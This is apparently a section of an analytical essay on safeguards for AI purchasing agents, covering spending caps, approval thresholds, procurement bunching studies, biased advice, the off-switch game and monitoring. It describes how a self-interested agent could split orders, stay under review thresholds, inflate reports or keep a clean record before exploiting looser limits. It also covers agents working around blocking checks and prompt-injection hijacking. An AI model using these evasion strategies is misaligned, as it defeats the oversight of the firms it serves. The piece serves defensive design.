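The $900 cap also depends on the firm knowing how its right spend varies. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who knows only the range, here $0 to $1,000, and judges a rule by its worst-case loss. If the agent wants to spend *b* dollars too much, and *b* is at most $500, no fixed rule has a worst-case loss below *b*², which is the loss with no limit. Any rule that lets spending vary with circumstances allows the agent to spend exactly what it wants in some circumstance.

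A randomised rule can do better. It always permits one low default amount, forbids the amounts just above it, and permits a higher range whose ends the principal draws at random. He and colleagues prove that the lowest possible worst-case loss is *a*₀², where *a*₀ is the default and

***a*₀ = *b*(1 − ½*e*^(1 − 1/*b*)).**

For an agent that wants $500 extra, the default is $408, the forbidden gap runs to $592, and the worst-case loss falls by a third. In a simpler version, the firm permits only $250 one time in three and any amount from $500 to $1,000 otherwise, which lowers the worst-case loss by a quarter. For an agent that wants $100 extra, the default is $99.99 and the improvement is about one part in 8,000. Small biases are probably the most common, and for them the mechanism achieves almost nothing.

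If the firm also knows how much it should spend on average, and that amount exceeds the agent's bias, Jia shows that the firm gets the best guarantee by drawing the cap at random and announcing it before the agent chooses. Any fixed cap works badly for some pattern of needs, and a random draw avoids committing to a single cap. If the firm knows the full pattern of needs, a random cap does no better than the best fixed one.

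A firm usually learns its spending pattern from past orders, which a self-interested agent will have inflated. In the $100 example, the recorded orders run from $100 to $1,100. If the firm takes this as the true range and applies the same rule, it sets a cap of $1,000, which cuts the loss by 7% instead of 13%.

### Orders kept just under the threshold

An approval threshold is weak because the agent can influence how large a purchase looks. Public purchasing provides good evidence of what people do in that position, because the law usually requires a more open and demanding procedure above a set value.

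In Colombia, the thresholds depend on each public body's budget and move every January with the minimum wage. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, compared the number of purchases just below each threshold with the number a smooth distribution would predict. Below the threshold for small purchases, they found 49,631 more than predicted, which was 86% of all purchases within five per cent below the threshold. The spike moved when the threshold moved, so round numbers cannot explain it. In Chile, which has similar rules, there was no spike at a former cutoff that a reform had abolished.

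The best-known way to get around a spending limit is to split one purchase into several. A US federal rule forbids this for government purchase cards. *Short Take*, a summary by the law firm Jackson Kelly, reports that auditors of the General Services Administration, which buys for other federal agencies, found it happening anyway. The summary gives the example of $5,000 of office furniture charged in two parts, each under a $3,000 limit.

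Splitting explains little of the Colombian excess of purchases just under the line, however. These purchases were no more likely than other small purchases to have a companion order for similar goods from the same office within 45 days, though the companion order went to the same supplier slightly more often. At the higher threshold, above which a buyer must normally hold an open tender, the more noticeable method is to add to the contract after signing it. Colombian law allows additions of up to 50%, and 46.2% of the contracts kept under that threshold ended up above it.

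These contracts averaged 3.5 bidders and a discount of 4.6%, compared with 7.0 bidders and 8.7% for contracts just over the threshold. Ordinary contracts of the same size attracted almost as few bidders, so most of the difference in bidder numbers comes from the lighter procedure. That is a reason to avoid the stricter procedure, whatever the official's motive.

It is hard to tell from the figures why an official stays under a threshold. He may want to spare his office a delay, avoid paperwork or favour a friend. Studies of two other countries offer stronger hints of self-interest. In the Czech Republic, Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that contracts bunched below newly introduced thresholds and that the manipulated ones were about three times as likely to go to firms with anonymous owners. In the Philippines, Villamil and Kertész (2026), in *Recurrent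 losers*, looked for tenders in which one bidder lost to the winner suspiciously often across many contests. Budgets just below a ceiling of 150 million pesos were about three times as common in those tenders as in markets without such pairs. They stress that their method cannot prove collusion, because a stronger firm can also beat the same rival repeatedly.

These buyers are all people, but an AI agent that stands to gain from avoiding review could do the same, and it could place many small orders with less effort than an official could.

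### Cumulative limits

The usual remedy for splitting orders is to count purchases together. With a $200 threshold, the hypothetical firm's agent could buy $5,000 of goods in 25 orders of $200 without review. Splitting would not avoid review if the firm checked the agent's spending each time its unreviewed total across all sellers reached $200.

This requires 90 reviews a month, since the firm's 900 purchases at $20 come to $18,000 and each review covers ten of them. At $2 a review they cost $180, which equals the expected loss from honest errors on those purchases. A reviewer who catches every error therefore saves the firm as much as the reviews cost, and the protection against splitting is free. But checking ten purchases probably takes longer than checking one. If each batch takes five minutes, the 90 reviews cost $450, and the firm might prefer to review every $1,000 of small spending,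 at a cost of $90.

*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) gives a theoretical reason for limiting totals. When an agent makes two decisions, it can be best to fix their sum and let the agent divide it. Suppose the agent has two of the orders described above, with unrelated needs, and wants the same extra amount on each. If the firm fixes the total at $1,000, the agent cannot inflate both orders, and it divides the money as the firm would. The drawback is that the total cannot adjust when both needs are high or both are low. In this example, a fixed total is better than separate caps only if the agent wants more than $250 extra on each order.

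Cumulative limits don't stop an agent from naming a low price and adding to it later. To prevent this, the firm has to count additions toward the threshold and reject any charge above the approved amount.

The firm can also copy the Colombian test. A cluster of orders just under the $200 threshold proves little by itself, since shops often charge $199. If the firm raises the threshold to $230 and the cluster moves to just under $230, the agent is responding to the threshold, which an honest agent that misreads pages would not do.

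### Who notices that a purchase was bad

A refund returns the money whatever the agent's motive, but only if somebody notices the problem in time. Honest errors are often easy to notice. But if a self-interested agent buys the right toner from a seller who charges 10% too much, the firm gets what it wanted and sees no reason to return it.

If the agent paid 10% too much on everything, the invented firm would lose $9,500 a month, ten times its expected loss from honest errors. To detect this, someone has to compare prices with a benchmark that the agent did not choose. If honest prices typically differ from the benchmark by 20%, the firm can't detect a 10% overcharge from one order. But the average of 64 comparisons is accurate to about 2.5%, which is enough to detect a steady 10% overcharge. At $2 each, the comparisons would cost $128.

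Spot checks are much less useful against rare accidents, since a 2% error rate produces only about one bad purchase in 64. They also miss an agent that overpays only occasionally. If it pays 10% too much on one order in ten, the firm loses $950 a month, but the average gap is 1%, well within the noise. The firm would have to compare about 1,600 orders to detect a gap that small.

When the firm discovers an overcharge, it can recover less by returning goods than it might seem. Returning a $300 order to save $30 is worth six minutes of someone's time, but returning a $20 order to save $2 isn't, so stopping the agent matters more than undoing its purchases.

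A principal who doubts the agent's motives should get notices of orders and cancellation deadlines directly from the seller or the card issuer, not through the agent.

### Advice from a biased agent

Escalation relies on what the agent chooses to report. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed such reports in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an agent who knows more than the principal sends a message, and the principal then decides what to do. The principal cannot check the message, and sending it does not in itself benefit or harm the agent.

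An agent handling the same orders might want to spend $100 more than is right. If the firm believed the agent's figure, the agent would name an amount $100 too high. The firm would learn to subtract $100, the agent would then add $200, and so on, until the firm could believe no exact figure. Crawford and Sobel proved that such an agent can credibly report only a range. Here, the most it can credibly convey is whether the right spend is below or above $300, and the firm then spends the middle of the reported range, $150 or $650. The dividing line is $300 because when that is the right spend, the agent wants $400, which is halfway between $150 and $650, so it is indifferent between the two reports. An agent that wants at least $250 extra cannot credibly convey anything.

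| Arrangement | Typical error |
|---|---|
| The firm decides without the agent | $289 |
| The agent advises and the firm decides | $176 |
| The agent decides without a cap | $100 |
| The agent decides under a $900 cap | $93 |

The firm does worse by asking this agent for advice and then deciding than by letting it buy, because the advice loses most of the detail in what the agent knows, while its purchases use all of it. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, extend the model to a principal who deals with a series of agents over time. They find that when the bias is small, it is again best to let the agent decide up to a threshold.

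When an unreliable agent says it is "95% sure", it may be badly calibrated, but the firm can compare its stated confidence with past results and correct for the error. A self-interested agent can say "99.9% sure" about the purchases it wants and "70% sure" about those it doesn't care about, and the correction will fail whenever the agent changes this pattern. Escalation helps against such an agent only if the human who gets the question has information that doesn't come from the agent.

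### When an agent gains by deferring

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell asked in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) when an agent would want a human to be able to stop it. In their model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off. The robot wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is.

Suppose a buying agent thinks a purchase has a 70% chance of being worth $60 to the firm and a 30% chance of costing it $100. Buying gains the firm $12 on average (70% of $60 less 30% of $100), and doing nothing gains it nothing. If the agent instead spends $2 to ask an employee who knows the answer, the purchase goes ahead only when it is good, and the firm gains $40 on average (70% of $60 less $2). In general, if *U* is the value of the action to the human, asking is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), ignoring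 its cost. That is never less than the value of acting or of doing nothing. An agent that is unsure and shares the human's goal therefore has its own reason to defer.

The advantage disappears if the agent is certain, because it then learns nothing from the human's answer. It also shrinks as the human makes more mistakes. If the employee's catch rate were as low as that of Anthropic's testers, asking would still add about $2 to the firm's average gain. If the employee also refused one good purchase in ten, asking would reduce the average gain by about $2.

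Now suppose the agent earns a $5 commission on the sale and cares about nothing else.

| What the agent wants | Buy at once | Do nothing | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's gain | $12 | $0 | $40 |
| Its own commission | $5 | $0 | $3.50 |

Asking for approval lowers a self-interested agent's expected commission, however uncertain the agent is about what the firm wants. The result of the game shows how to build agents that accept oversight only if they already care about the principal's goals, though it is sometimes read more broadly. Developers can make an agent less certain about what its principal wants, but they also have to make it care. If they could be sure of that, the principal would not need protection from the agent's self-interest.

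The practical response is to have software outside the agent decide when to ask a human. It can refer a purchase because the price is high, the seller is new or the task has taken unusually many steps, and it can refer a few others at random. The employee needs to see the original order page as well as the agent's summary, and to answer through a channel that the agent cannot use. This is an approval rule with several triggers, and it loses the main attraction of escalation, which was that an agent might have doubts that no outside rule could detect.

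### A clean record at low stakes

The rule that 300 clean purchases support an error rate of at most about 1% assumes that the chance of a bad purchase stays the same after the firm raises the limit. With a self-interested agent, that chance may change.

Suppose an agent can take 10% of any purchase for itself. It gives up $2 by handling a $20 order honestly, or $600 over 300 orders. If the firm then lets it make ten $5,000 purchases a month alone, it can take $5,000 a month. A self-interested agent that can wait will produce the same record as an honest agent with the same accident rate, so the firm cannot use the record to tell them apart. The record can rule out only a self-interested agent that cannot wait.

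The invented firm gains very little by relaxing its limits, so the risk is hard to justify. At an error rate of 1%, reviewing the ninety $300 purchases costs $180 a month and avoids $135 of expected loss, so the firm saves $45 a month by stopping. If the agent then began to take 10% of this spending, the firm would lose $2,700 a month. Assuming that reviews would have caught this, the firm should keep reviewing if it puts the chance of such a change above 1.7%. Few people who think the agent might be self-interested could be confident that the chance is lower.

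The case for relaxing limits is much stronger for agents that only make mistakes, and the same firm might reasonably conclude that it is paying $45 a month to insure against something that will not happen. A fixed ceiling, which stays in place however good the agent's record, limits the loss if the firm is wrong. The firm can also keep reviewing a small random share of purchases at every price. Reviewing one $300 purchase in ten costs $18 a month and, if the reviewer compares prices, would usually catch within a few weeks an agent that had begun to overcharge on all of them.

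### Overeager and hijacked agents

In Holmström's terms, an overeager agent is biased toward spending more than it should, as Heyneman's agent was when a sponsorship seemed to be the way to get a speaking slot. A cap still lets it overspend below the limit. It may also keep an order under a threshold to finish sooner, as a busy official might. Anthropic has recorded coding agents working around checks that blocked their tasks.

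But an overeager agent gains nothing by hiding what it did or what it paid. Its reports are as useful as an honest agent's, so the principal can cancel a purchase if the terms allow, and its behaviour on small purchases is some guide to its behaviour on larger ones. Telling it to ask when uncertain fails, because it may be quite sure that it is helping. It needs a rule about permission instead. Anthropic's automated reviewer treats everything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "can we fix this?" does not authorise a repair. Anthropic tuned the reviewer to overeager actions and honest mistakes because it had examples of those. The reviewer's 17% miss rate on overeager actions therefore does not show how well it would catch an agent with its own goal.

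An agent hijacked by prompt injection resembles the commission-driven agent while the attack lasts. The attacker usually wants as much as he can get, so the agent may spend up to the cap. A hard cap is most useful in this case, especially combined with a list of permitted sellers. Refunds help little if the attacker is the seller. The agent's confidence and record are not useful evidence, because the attacker can tell it to be confident and it earned its record before the attack.

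Unlike lasting self-interest, an attack has to reach the agent from outside, so a developer can look for it in incoming material. Anthropic scans what its agent reads for planted instructions and adds a warning when it finds something suspicious. Because the separate reviewer never sees that material, an attack has to get past the scan and then make the agent do something the user appears to have wanted. When the agent passes work to another agent, the reviewer checks the handover and checks again when the results come back, because the second agent may have read something harmful in the meantime.

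### The safeguards compared

The costs in the table are for the invented firm with a 2% error rate. They leave out lost deals and the time needed to set up each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Value given up each month | Unreliable agent | Overeager agent | Hijacked agent | Self-interested agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 cap, with an employee buying above it | $60 of saved time | Stops extreme amounts, misses wrong choices | Limits payments, but not promises | Limits the theft | Limits each loss, but allows steady overspending below the cap |
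| Approval above $200 | $200 of reviewing | Stops the errors that the reviewer notices | Works if orders count together | Works if the reviewer sees the real order | Needs cumulative limits and price comparisons |
| Refundable terms on everything, at 0.5% extra | $475 | Recover errors noticed in time | Work well, because the agent reports what it did | Little use if the attacker is the seller | Little use unless somebody checks prices |
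| Asking when unsure | About $119 of questions | Works if the agent's doubts are informative | Weak, because the agent feels sure | None | None, unless outside software decides when to ask |
| Limits that rise with a clean record | None; saves about $45 of reviewing once the error rate is 1% | Sound for similar purchases | Some guide to habits | None, because the record predates the attack | None if the agent can wait |
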